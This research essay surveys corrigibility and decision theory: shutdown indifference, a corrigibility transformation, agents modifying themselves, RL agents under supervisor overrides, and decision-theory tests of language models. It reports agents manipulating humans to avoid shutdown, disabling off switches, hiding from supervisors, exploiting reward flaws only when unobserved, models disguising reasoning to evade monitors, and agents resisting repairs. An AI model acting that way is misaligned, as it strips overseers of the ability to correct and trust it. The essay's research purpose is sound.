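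The assumption can fail. In a counterexample by Carey and Everitt, a human wants the agent to shut down half of the time and normally asks for this when they want it. If the agent manipulates them, they sometimes fail to ask. Manipulation also earns the agent a small bonus on its normal task, so agents with either the conditional or the causal design manipulate the human. The human's expected utility is then −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent always shut down. Indifference removes the agent's motive to manipulate in order to avoid shutdown, but it doesn't remove other motives, such as the bonus, for acts that mislead the human as a side effect.

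Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that maximises reward subject to the three conditions. It gives the right result by construction, but vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt admit that designers who already had this function could build an agent to maximise it.

### A free option to refuse

Hudson, in a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, approaches the problem by letting the agent refuse. A shutdown button becomes a button that asks the agent to shut down. Each act then has two parts, an ordinary act a and a decision to accept or refuse any update that arrives while the agent is carrying it out. Let Q(s, a, refuse) be the expected discounted reward, under the original goal, of doing a in state s while refusing updates and then continuing to pursue that goal. The *corrigibility transformation*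 replaces the original reward with

R(s, a, refuse) = Q(s, a, refuse)

R(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ

where δ is a small positive bonus. The agent maximises only this immediate reward. Its concern for the future survives inside Q, but it has no stake in keeping its goal for later.

Hudson illustrates the idea with an agent crossing a grid to reach a target. On the way it must pass a tile that may send a shutdown request, unless it first takes a detour to press a button that disables the tile. With invented values and δ = 0.5, the transformation works as follows:

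| | Original: refuse | Original: accept | Transformed: refuse | Transformed: accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Disable the tile first | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.5 |

An agent with the original goal goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If designers take away its ability to refuse, it disables the tile, since 9 is more than 1. The transformed agent goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown. Disabling the tile no longer gains it anything, because its reward is calculated as if it were going to refuse anyway. It also has no reason to provoke a request, since it gets δ for being willing to accept whether or not a request arrives.

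Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until the first request, the agent serves the original goal as well as an agent that pursues it directly. The second result assumes that an act has the same consequences whatever goal the agent has, except possibly for whether that goal survives. This assumption fails if predictors or overseers respond to the agent's goals. Hudson suggests that such failures would usually favour corrigible agents, because people would be more willing to cooperate with them.

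The drawback is that the designer must give the agent a working means of refusal, which it might use if training goes wrong. The scheme also doesn't rule out acts that disable requests without lowering Q, so Hudson recommends building the update channels so that disrupting them always lowers Q. The agent will not give up any Q to repair a channel that breaks by accident, because the bonus does not depend on whether requests get through.

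Hudson extends the power of refusal to every agent that the first one creates, directly or through its successors. An update to any of them needs the consent of all its predecessors, so a correctable successor no longer threatens the original goal. Any act that creates a successor without this property incurs a penalty. The proof assumes that the set of such acts is known. In practice, this requires defining when an agent has created another agent, which Hudson acknowledges remains to be done.

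### How trained agents behaved

Hudson tested the transformation by training small neural networks in two grid worlds. In the first, two tiles each sent a shutdown signal with 90% probability, one through a proper channel and the other through an improper one. The agent could disable either tile, but the desired behaviour was to disable only the improper one. Over 64 training runs, the transformed agents accepted a proper shutdown in 89% of runs when both tiles started active and in 92% when only the proper tile did, which is about as often as the signal arrived. None of the four alternatives reached 10%.

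Removing the ability to refuse did not help. When only the proper tile was active, agents without that ability disabled the tile in 80% of runs. Adding a large reward for shutdown also failed, because agents offered that reward usually refused the signal.

In the second world, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update to a policy of picking only ripe fruit. When fruit was plentiful, transformed agents accepted an update in 98% of tests and standard agents in 5%. Agents that could not refuse updates avoided the supervised fruit, picking 0.33 pieces on average compared with 7.8 for standard agents. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, but less well when it was scarce.

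Hudson also applied the idea to language models through prompting alone. In coding tasks, the prompt greatly reduced how often the models disguised their written reasoning to keep a monitor from catching them and shutting them down. This is encouraging, but a model following an instruction in its prompt is weaker evidence for the idea than a model acquiring the goal in training. The grid-world experiments test the goal itself, but their agents have few ways to avoid an update and no way to mislead an overseer.

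### Is refusal a condition or an intervention?

Hudson describes the target as a prediction of reward conditional on refusing updates. This resembles the conditional expectation that led to the arm, but it conditions on one of the agent's own acts rather than on "nobody presses the button", an event that may depend on the coin. If the agent builds an arm that requests shutdown on tails, and the agent then refuses the request, it still receives the reward for tails. The arm is therefore worth 5, as it is under an intervention.

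The two readings can't differ in the formal model, because the model stipulates the probability of each next state given the present state and act, and the act provides no evidence about anything hidden. They could differ for an agent that takes its own refusal as a sign of good conditions. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, an earlier post about the transformation, deals with this by assuming that agents follow causal decision theory. It adds that readers who doubt that training produces such agents should treat causal decision theory as part of the specification. One commenter doubts this, arguing that language models can adopt other decision theories and that training adjusts a whole policy, which seems closer to functional decision theory.

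An agent can also lose the causal reading when it learns Q from experience. Transformed agents nearly always accept updates, so they produce little data about refusing. Hudson suggests also using the occasions when an agent was willing to accept but no signal came, since accepting and refusing then lead to the same results. But selecting those occasions amounts to conditioning on "no request". If an arm requests shutdown on tails, the coin landed heads on every occasion without a request, and the arm appears to be worth 10 again. If overseers mostly order changes in bad conditions, an agent using the same data would estimate the value of keeping the old policy at 92 instead of 60.

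In both grid worlds, only chance determined whether a signal followed a given act in a given place, so the shortcut was harmless. Human overseers send corrections for reasons, usually reasons related to how well things are going. With human overseers, the designers would need data from real refusals or a causal model that adjusts for what the overseers know.

### Is the switching problem solved?

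Holtman states that the agents in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* meet all five requirements of Soares and colleagues and have an incentive to protect key parts of their own safety layer. Hudson claims the same for the transformation combined with its extension to successors. If either is right, designers know how to specify an agent that switches goals on request and is indifferent to whether the request comes.

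Holtman's main example is a simulated car factory that runs for 25 steps and builds ten cars in each. A petrol car is worth 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards, while an electric car is always worth 1. If the agent doesn't try to influence them, people press the button after step 6. The uncompensated agent diverts production into lobbying to delay them. Raising the value of an electric car after the press to exactly 2 stops the lobbying. Holtman has the agent calculate the compensating amount itself when the button is pressed, as Armstrong proposed, instead of fixing such a value in advance.

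Readers disagree about whether Holtman's design secures obedient successors. The answer depends on which counterfactual is used to calculate the agent's compensation, as a variation on the factory example shows. Suppose the agent chooses at the start between a machine that always builds petrol cars and one that switches to electric cars when it detects a button press. After a press, the agent's compensation is what the remaining 19 steps would have been worth under its old goal. If this means "had nobody pressed the button", both machines would have kept building petrol cars worth 380, so the agent is indifferent between them and would choose a machine that ignored the button if it were slightly cheaper. If it means "had the press failed to change the agent's goal", the obedient machine would still have detected the press and built electric cars worth 190, so the agent prefers the disobedient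 machine.

Causal indifference gives the right answer here. For the same 19 steps, the disobedient machine scores 380 supposing nobody presses the button and −380 supposing somebody does, for a total of 0. The obedient machine scores 380 + 190 = 570.

So the narrow problem arguably has a solution in theory, provided that the designers can specify exactly which event counts as a request and give the agent a correct causal model of its consequences. That would be real progress since 2015, but the five requirements are incomplete. Holtman mentions a later analysis of an agent that provably satisfies all five and is still less corrigible than its designers would want. None of the five requires the agent to keep its operators safe, informed and able to reach the button.

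## Which future policy the agent expects to follow, and tests with learning agents

Designers need indifference methods only if the agent expects its policy to change. An agent that plans as if it will always follow its present policy has no reason to prevent or provoke retraining, because retraining makes no difference to its forecast. In the overseers' example, an agent that foresees the possible change values blocking at 60 and leaving the overseers alone at 54.5. An agent that expects to keep its old policy whatever they decide values both options at 60, so it would not sacrifice any value to block.

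The policy an agent expects to follow is a separate matter from whether it uses evidential, causal or logical value. When disturbed sensors make blocking a symptom of bad conditions, an evidential agent that expects to keep its policy still values blocking at 36, but values leaving the overseers alone at 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84. A causal agent with the same expectation still values both at 60. To predict how an agent will respond to a change, we therefore need to know both which policy it expects to follow afterwards and how it supposes that policy to come about.

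### Three value functions

Everitt, Filan and colleagues compare three ways for an agent to value its own modification. Let u be the current utility function and π the policy under evaluation. Let u′ and π′ be the utility function and policy that the act installs for the next step, and h′ the history after the next observation. Q stands for the value of an act and V for the value of following a policy. In slightly simplified notation, the three value functions are

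Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u′(h′) + γ · V^π(h′) ]

Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[ u(h′) + γ · V^π(h′) ]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u(h′) + γ · V^π′(h′) ]

A hedonistic agent judges each step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent judges by its current utility function and expects π to keep choosing its actions, even if it has installed a different policy. A realistic agent also judges by its current utility function, but expects the installed policy, π′, to choose its actions.

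To illustrate how much these can differ, suppose the chess program with the bug earns 0.8 per step by its current utility function and γ is 0.9, so that carrying on is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. If it types the command that makes its utility function always return 1, it will play carelessly and earn only 0.3 per step by the old function.

| | Keep the utility function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
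| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 3.5 |

The hedonistic agent counts 1 for every step, for a total of 10. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing as before. The realistic agent counts 0.8 for the present step and 0.9 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.7 for the rest, so it would give up as much as 4.5 to avoid the replacement. The ignorant agent would type the command for a bonus of 0.1 and lose 4.4 overall without foreseeing it.

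Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that for the hedonistic agent, always installing the constant function is optimal after any history, because it yields the highest possible value, 1 / (1 − γ). They also prove that for the ignorant agent, two acts that differ only in what they install have equal value, because both lead to the same observations with the same probabilities and the formula then continues with π in either case. The ignorant agent will not seek out a harmful modification, but it may make one by accident.

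The theorem about the realistic agent is that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will also act optimally by the original utility function. Every possible observation has a positive probability in the model, so installing a policy that acts worse after one of them would have a lower value than keeping the present policy, and an optimal agent would not do it. The guarantee covers only histories that can arise, because installing a successor that would act badly in an impossible situation does not lower the value. The theorem is stronger than Hibbard's earlier result, which holds even for ignorant agents and shows that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but leaves open that others might.

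If a policy change leaves the agent's goal the same, u′ equals u, and the hedonistic formula becomes the ignorant one. The formulas then differ only in whether the agent foresees the change. Foresight protects the agent from damaging itself, but it also gives the agent a reason to resist designers who want to correct a badly specified utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues add that a realistic agent whose utility function is meant to improve as it learns from people will want to modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove its habit of exploring, since trying inferior acts usually lowers expected utility.

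The theorem about realistic agents also requires perfect choices. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents whose choices may fall short of the best by up to ε. A realistic agent of this kind discounts later losses, so a large loss far in the future can look smaller than ε when the agent picks its successor. By step t, the loss can reach

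min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is about 1.7 at step 50, and from step 67 the agent may have lost everything it could still have earned. Perfect optimisers with slightly wrong beliefs, utilities or discount factors do not get worse in this way, because they keep choosing successors that share their nearly correct view. These losses are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not say that a typical agent would deteriorate so badly. They show that foreseeing a change is not enough to prevent such losses if the agent makes small mistakes in comparing its options.

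### When a supervisor overrides the agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues consider only changes that the agent makes itself. For changes from outside, Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add one element to the standard model of reinforcement learning. In that model, known as a Markov decision process, the agent observes a state s, its policy picks an act a, and the act determines the reward and the probabilities of the next state. A modified-action Markov decision process adds a function

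P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that act a actually takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function can depend on the whole policy, not just on what the policy recommends in s. It can therefore represent a supervisor who inspects the inside of a neural network and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied, as well as a faulty motor or a ban on certain acts. If the state records that operators have retrained the agent, the function can also replace every later act with the one a new policy would choose.

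How a learning agent responds depends on what its algorithm tries to satisfy. Some algorithms search for the policy with the highest return:

E[ Σ_t γ^t · R_t | policy = π ]

where R_t is the reward at step t. Evolution strategies work this way. They try out slightly different policies and move towards those that score well, so anything an override does to the return affects the search.

Q-learning estimates the value of each act in each state instead, and looks for estimates that satisfy

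Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and a′ the next act. The function P_A does not appear in this equation, so its solution is the same as it would be if nobody ever overrode the agent. When a supervisor replaces one act with another, Q-learning credits the result to the act that took place, and the act the policy had chosen keeps its good name. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to this solution if every act takes place in every state infinitely often. They warn that overrides can prevent this.

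Sarsa, another standard algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of the next act, and "the next act" can be defined in different ways. *Virtual Sarsa* draws it from the agent's policy, so it ignores overrides, as Q-learning does. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the act that actually takes place, so it learns that supervisors will override it in later states. But it still chooses its present act as if nobody could override that act.

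In terms of the three value functions, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa act like ignorant agents, evolution strategies act like realistic ones, and empirical Sarsa falls in between. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignore overrides, so they have no incentive to escape them. Empirical Sarsa has an incentive to reach states where overrides matter less, for example by hiding from the supervisor. Evolution strategies have that incentive too, as well as an incentive to shape the policy itself so that it passes inspection.

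Empirical Sarsa may have no policy to converge to, because the values each policy produces may favor a different policy. In one example, an agent with γ = 0.9 chooses among three acts. Act 1 gives a reward of 2 and ends the game, act 2 gives −2 and ends the game, and act 3 gives 1 and lets the agent choose again. The supervisor changes act 3 into act 2, but only if the policy chooses act 3 with certainty. As long as the agent mixes acts 1 and 3, act 3 is worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the agent should always choose it. Once it does, its next act will be act 2, so act 3 is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 and the agent should switch to act 1.

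*Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model as a mechanised graph, like those of MacDermott and colleagues. The graph has an arrow from the mechanism that overrides the agent's actions to the agent's decision rule, because an agent that knows how people will override it can usually do better by adapting. The agent's individual decisions cannot respond to the result of an override, which comes after them. Training an agent to ignore overrides amounts to removing the arrow to its decision rule.

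### What the agents learned

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in an environment where a supervisor simulates the agent. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, though 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. It can then complete the task honestly, for a reward of 0 in simulation or 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward function, for a reward of 1 in simulation or 3 in reality. If the agent is about to act in reality, the supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, with a penalty of 3.

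In all 100 training runs, each algorithm settled on the same policy. The average returns in the table follow from the rewards and the 10% chance of a switch.

| | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
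| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw in the reward, and the supervisor kept stopping them. Empirical Sarsa anticipated being stopped and went to the simulation instead. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, which was possible only because the agent could tell the two apart. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest return may be the best to have, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

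Two other environments, both small grids, show the cost of ignoring overrides. In the first, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent disables its off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. In the second, the agent can pick up a small reward by drinking whisky, after which many of its moves are random and it struggles to reach the goal. Now Q-learning and virtual Sarsa made the mistake and drank, while the other two stayed sober. (Some runs of virtual Sarsa wavered about the off switch, probably because of the learning rate.)

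An agent can handle both the whisky and the supervisor correctly if its designers tell it which kind of change it faces. They could record the act the agent chose before the whisky altered it, so that drunkenness counts as part of how the world responds to that choice. A Q-learning agent would then learn to avoid whisky and still ignore the supervisor. This works only if the alteration depends on the act the policy chooses in that state, so it cannot represent a supervisor who examines what the policy would do in other states, such as the one who runs the simulation.

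### Scoring policies and scoring acts

The return of a whole policy reflects every way the world responds to that policy, including the responses of a supervisor who has simulated the agent, other drivers who know its habits, or copies of it working nearby. The score is the expected return given the policy, so it resembles policy-evidential value. But when a search program picks policies to test without information about the hidden state, it works like a randomised trial. The choice of policy is then no evidence of bad roads or of a parasite, so the score leaves out the correlations of the smoking lesion and keeps those of Newcomb's problem. Records of policies that operators installed for their own reasons would not reliably exclude the smoking-lesion correlations.

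Algorithms that update the value of one act at a time can miss how the environment responds to the policy itself. Bell and colleagues study these algorithms in *Newcomblike decision processes*, where rewards and transitions may depend directly on the policy as well as on the act. Let q_π(a) be the expected reward of act a while the agent's policy is π. A policy π is *strongly ratifiable* if every act it ever takes has the highest q_π available. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate and the learner increasingly favours the act with the highest estimate, any policy it converges to is strongly ratifiable.

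In one version of Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one, however often the agent takes one box. A learning agent therefore drifts towards always taking both and ends up with 5, although always taking one box would earn 10. An agent that stops exploring early can stay with one box, but only because it never learns what taking both would pay.

The same thing happens with overseers who simulate the agent before giving it a role worth 100 or 50. Suppose the agent and its simulation each accept a costly change with probability p. Accepting then earns 35 + 50p on average, and resisting earns 50 + 50p. A step-by-step learner drifts towards resisting and gets 50, while an agent trained by scoring whole policies can find that always accepting earns 85. Step-by-step learning made agents leave the off switch alone in the grid world but makes the agent resist here, so a designer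 who wants an agent to accept changes can't simply prefer one kind of training.

Every such environment has a strongly ratifiable policy if its rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach one. In the story of Death's appointment book, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An algorithm that nearly always picks whichever act currently looks best cannot settle on it. A softmax learner, which takes better-looking acts more often and favours them more strongly over time, can. In a version where meeting Death in Aleppo carries a smaller penalty, this learner reliably settled on going to Aleppo two thirds of the time, as long as its preference for better-looking acts strengthened slowly enough. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which even a softmax learner whose preference strengthens slowly almost surely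 never settles.

An agent can have several ratifiable policies, some worse than others. Suppose it plays against an opponent that draws its acts from the same policy, and each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *b* is ratifiable, because an agent that switched to *a* while its opponent still chose *b* would get nothing. A learner can therefore get stuck earning 1 when it could earn 2.

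Bell and colleagues contrast their learners with earlier ones that attach values directly to policies, or to whatever the agent chooses, and usually converge to the option with the highest evidential value. They mention learning the expected return as a function of the policy as a possible remedy, but say it remains to be seen how practical this is. Aryal and colleagues instead use a learner that plans for the worst case over a set of possible environments. They have implemented it for single-state problems, including Newcomb-like ones.

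The source of the reward matters too. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an overseer who rewards an agent according to their own estimate of how good its act was. The agent uses a decision theory to maximise reward, and the overseer uses one to calculate it. If an overseer in Newcomb's problem sees only that the agent took one box and pays it the evidential value of doing so, $990,000, even a causal agent has a reason to take one box.

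### What language models say and learn

The first tests of language models looked at what the models recommend. In December 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. They found that more capable models, and those that reasoned better about decision theory, were more likely to recommend taking one box. The set, now called DTBench, has 407 questions with correct answers and another 130 about attitudes (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, 2026). On the questions with correct answers, random guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI, and by August 2026 Claude Fable 5 was scoring 98%. One sample question, which appears in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), asks whether Alice should buy a sleep mask before a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Leading models can evidently work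 out what each theory recommends, but these scores don't show which theory they follow.

In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that every major model the author tried chose one box. The author also had pilot results in which fewer models cooperated with a twin, although the two problems have nearly the same structure. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, found that seven newer models also took one box. The six that answered the smoking lesion puzzle all said they would smoke. Functional decision theory recommends both taking one box and smoking.

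A follow-up question that cut the prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001 makes that interpretation less convincing. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box is then worth about $991 and taking both about $1,010 on both the evidential and logical readings, so an agent that followed either would switch to two boxes. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched. Grok calculated roughly the same two values and still took one box, which would be right only if the predictor were more than 99.95% accurate. The models may therefore have learned the usual answer to a famous puzzle rather than a general way of valuing acts, though a few single prompts are weak evidence either way.

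Training can change what a model endorses. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on 32 prompts in which it plays against a copy of itself. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer against the others, and reinforced those that beat the average. If a share c of the other answers cooperate, cooperating earns 2c − 1 and defecting earns 2c. Defecting always earns 1 point more, so the model learned to defect, even though two cooperating copies get 1 point each and two defecting copies get nothing.

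The effect spread beyond the game. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with the evidential theory to agreeing only with the causal one, and 2 moved the other way. The researchers chose a very simple setting to make the effect easy to observe, and they don't know how large it would be in commercial training. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no such training in the study, named functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 samples.

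Readers of the note on Kimi connected its result with that of Bell and colleagues. One reader explained why common training methods would also teach a model to take both boxes. All the answers in a group come from the same model, so the prediction is the same for each, and answers that take both boxes score higher. If training instead compares models with slightly different weights, as evolution strategies do, models more likely to take one box also get better predictions, so training can favour one-boxing. Training on a team's total reward would likewise favour cooperation between twins. Other readers doubted that Kimi's defection shows causal reasoning, because training rewards an answer only for scoring better than others in its group, and functional decision theory might also recommend defecting in that contest.

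None of these tests measures how a model values a change to its own policy. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues describe DTBench as covering predictions of a model's behaviour and its dealings with near-copies, but do not mention retraining or replacement. Shutdown experiments record whether models resist, but a model could resist on any of the three readings. The variants of the overseers' example with disturbed sensors and with many copies could distinguish the readings. If blocking gives no evidence about conditions, a model that is indifferent between blocking and leaving the overseers alone is probably planning as if its policy will stay the same.

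## Whether an agent would replace its own way of valuing policies

An agent's way of valuing policies helps determine what it does after each history, so it is part of the agent's policy. An agent that can rewrite itself can therefore ask whether things would go better if it used a different decision theory. It has to answer using its current theory, and some theories imply that it should replace them. Soares and Fallenstein call such theories "unstable under reflection".

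### Paying for a contract

Everitt, Leike and Hutter provide a simple test. Before Newcomb's problem begins, the agent may pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The predictor makes its prediction afterwards. For an agent that has signed, taking both boxes is $1,000 worse than taking one, whatever the opaque box holds. In the model, the predictor therefore fills the box whenever the agent signs. With a predictor that is 99% accurate, the four policies have these values in dollars:

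| | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Sign, take both | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Refuse, take both | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The evidential agent refuses to sign because it will take one box anyway, and it expects $990,000. The causal agent signs, takes one box and gets $700,000. It would do better if it could decide now to take one box later, but it foresees that it would change its mind once the prediction was made, so it pays $300,000 to prevent that.

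The causal values for refusing assume that the box is 50% likely to be full if the agent refuses. But a causal agent that knows it will take both boxes should expect the predictor to know this too. Refusing is then worth about $11,000 to it, and it would pay up to $989,000 for the contract. At the stated price, it signs as long as it thinks the box has less than a 69.9% chance of being full without the contract.

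If the predictor has already made its prediction, signing can no longer affect whether the box is full. Let p be the probability that it is full. Signing and taking one box is worth $1,000,000p − $300,000, and refusing and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. Signing is therefore worth $301,000 less, whatever p is. The causal agent would turn down even a free contract, and would pay up to $1,000 to avoid being bound by one. The evidential agent refuses the contract whether it is offered before or after the prediction.

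### Son of CDT

Soares and Fallenstein find the same reversal in a prisoner's dilemma between copies. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. A causal agent can rewrite itself at time 1. Someone copies it at time 2, each copy can rewrite itself at time 3, and they play at time 4. At time 1, rewriting itself to cooperate makes both copies cooperate, so the agent does it. If it hasn't done so by time 3, it refuses, because the same rewrite would then lower its payoff by 1 whatever the other copy did. Its preferences are the same at both times, but by time 3 it can no longer causally affect the other copy.

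A causal agent that foresees this will want to stop its later self from reasoning afresh. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an agent that rewrites itself at time t should install a rule that always does what would have been best by the causal suppositions the agent could make at t. Decision theorists call the result "son of CDT" (CDT is causal decision theory). In Newcomb's problem, according to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor itself, but takes both if the predictor examined only the original agent and worked out what successor it would build.

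The causal agent has reason to build a successor that respects the connection between a prediction and the successor's choice only if the prediction depends causally on the rewrite. If a predictor works from an old copy of the code, the rewrite cannot affect the prediction, even if it is made next year, so the successor will ignore the connection. By the causal agent's calculation, a successor that always took one box would lose $1,000 every time it met such a predictor and gain nothing.

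The successor's choices match neither those of an evidential agent nor those of a logical one:

| | Evidential | Causal, never rewritten | Son of CDT | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, predictor examined the successor | One box | Both | One box | One box |
| Newcomb, predictor examined only the old code | One box | Both | Both | One box |
| Kitten and parasite | Refrain | Pet | Pet | Pet |

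For the agents that do not rewrite themselves, the first two rows differ only in when the predictor examined the agent. Son of CDT pets the kitten because no rewrite could affect whether it is infected. Unlike the logical agent, it disregards anything that ran its parent's code before the rewrite or independently of the rewrite.

This gap can be expensive. In Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail", a researcher has obtained an agent's original source code and may release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. After the researcher obtains the code but before the researcher decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it will never pay. If the original code would lead the agent to make this change, the researcher can predict this and will not release the virus.

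A causal agent does not make the change, because it treats the researcher's analysis of the old code as independent of what it does now. If it thinks the virus will come with probability r, it expects a commitment to refuse to lose it r × $50 million, since refusing costs $150 million and paying costs $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent sure of being blackmailed would pay $49 million to keep the patch from being installed. The agent would therefore resist programmers who tried to repair its decision theory, even though they and the agent agreed completely about its goals.

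### What an evidential agent would bind itself to

Soares and Fallenstein say that evidential decision theory is unstable for similar reasons. An example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the opaque box is opened in front of the agent before it chooses, and the predictor is 99% accurate about the final choice, however the agent comes to make it. An evidential agent knows that it will take both boxes once it has seen inside, so it expects $11,000. If it bound itself before looking to take one box, it would expect $990,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 to be bound.

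The causal agent would pay to bind itself only before the prediction. The evidential agent would also pay after the prediction, until it sees what is in the box, because binding itself is still good news about the contents. Once it has looked, being bound would only cost it $1,000. Similarly, in the scandal case, an evidential agent would pay up to $99.6 million to become one that refuses the researcher's request, but only before the message arrives.

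A causal agent stops caring about a correlation once it can no longer affect the other side of it, whereas an evidential agent does so once it has observed the other side. The evidential agent's successor therefore ignores different correlations than son of CDT, the causal agent's successor, does.

### Updateless choice

Both agents would do better by their own lights if they chose a whole policy early and kept to it. Abram Demski, in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, calls a decision theory *updateless* if it results from asking another theory to choose a policy as soon as the agent exists. If E₀ is the expectation under the agent's initial beliefs, the evidential and causal versions choose

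π* = argmax_π E₀[ U | π ]

π* = argmax_π E₀[ U | do(π) ]

After any history h, the agent takes the act π*(h) and does not rank the policies again using what it has learned. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this never does worse than updating, judged by the initial standard, because an agent choosing among policies can always pick the one that acts as an updating agent would.

The causal version is still vulnerable to predictions based on facts from before its first moment. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor who reads an agent's genes at birth. A causal agent that chooses its policy any time after that takes both boxes, while the evidential version takes one.

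Demski suspected that updateless evidential choice could handle every case that seems to need causal reasoning, and then looked for a counterexample. In the usual smoking lesion problem, evidential agents never smoke, so Demski's version makes the correlation arise among evidential agents themselves. A factory has built equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoking is worth 10 to one kind and −1 to the other, and being destroyed is worth −100 to both. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every robot that likes smoking, whether or not it smokes.

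The robots know all this, but not which kind they are. The part of each robot that calculates the value of acts has access to its utility function, but the part that holds its beliefs does not. The robot also cannot observe its own calculations, so it can learn its preferences only from what it does. This rules out the tickle defence.

Suppose every robot occasionally smokes at random. If the robots that like smoking smoked freely, smoking would be strong evidence of being on the list, so they would stop. If they smoked no more often than the others, smoking would be no evidence at all, so they would start. A reader calculates in the comments that, with equal numbers of each kind, this settles when robots that like smoking smoke about 1.5 times as often as the others. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being on the list, so for one that likes smoking, smoking is worth 0.6 × (−100)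 + 10 = −50, the same as not smoking. If the random smoking is rare, these robots hardly ever smoke, so they miss a pleasure worth 10, and the hunter destroys them all anyway. A causal robot that likes smoking keeps the probability of being on the list at 50%, so it values smoking at −40 and not smoking at −50, and it smokes.

Demski argues that choosing earlier doesn't help. An updateless agent gains by ignoring something it has learned, but these robots have learned nothing they could ignore. They also can't adopt the policy "smoke if you like smoking", because they don't observe their own tastes.

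The example may count against the robots' design more than against the evidential theory. One commenter changed the payoffs so that the robots no longer mind being destroyed and the causal robots lose. Robots that like smoking get 10 from smoking if the hunter then destroys them and −90 if not. The others always lose 100 by smoking, and not smoking is worth 0. A causal robot that likes smoking calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains, although the hunter is certain to destroy it. An evidential robot reasons that only robots that like smoking would ever choose to smoke, so it smokes and gets 10. The commenter blamed the calculation, in which a robot values outcomes by its real tastes while assigning some probability to having the opposite tastes. Another reader thought the causal robot was right to abstain, given what it could know. Demski concedes that these robots are badly designed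 and would have preferred an example without that flaw.

### Does the logical reading endorse itself?

Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that handles retro blackmail differently. The agent would reason that the researcher's analysis of its original code covers the decision it is now making, so if it commits to refusing, the analysed version will refuse too and no virus will come. On this reading, the agent accepts the patch that a causal agent would pay to avoid, though an agent that already reasoned this way would hardly need the patch.

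The broader claim is that an updateless agent using logical values never has a reason to replace its decision theory. Let π* be the best policy from the agent's initial standpoint, and suppose that after history h the agent considers switching to another policy π′. "Follow π* until h, then π′" is itself a policy, and the agent has already ranked it no higher than π*. The agent still uses that ranking after h, so switching can't be an improvement by its own standard.

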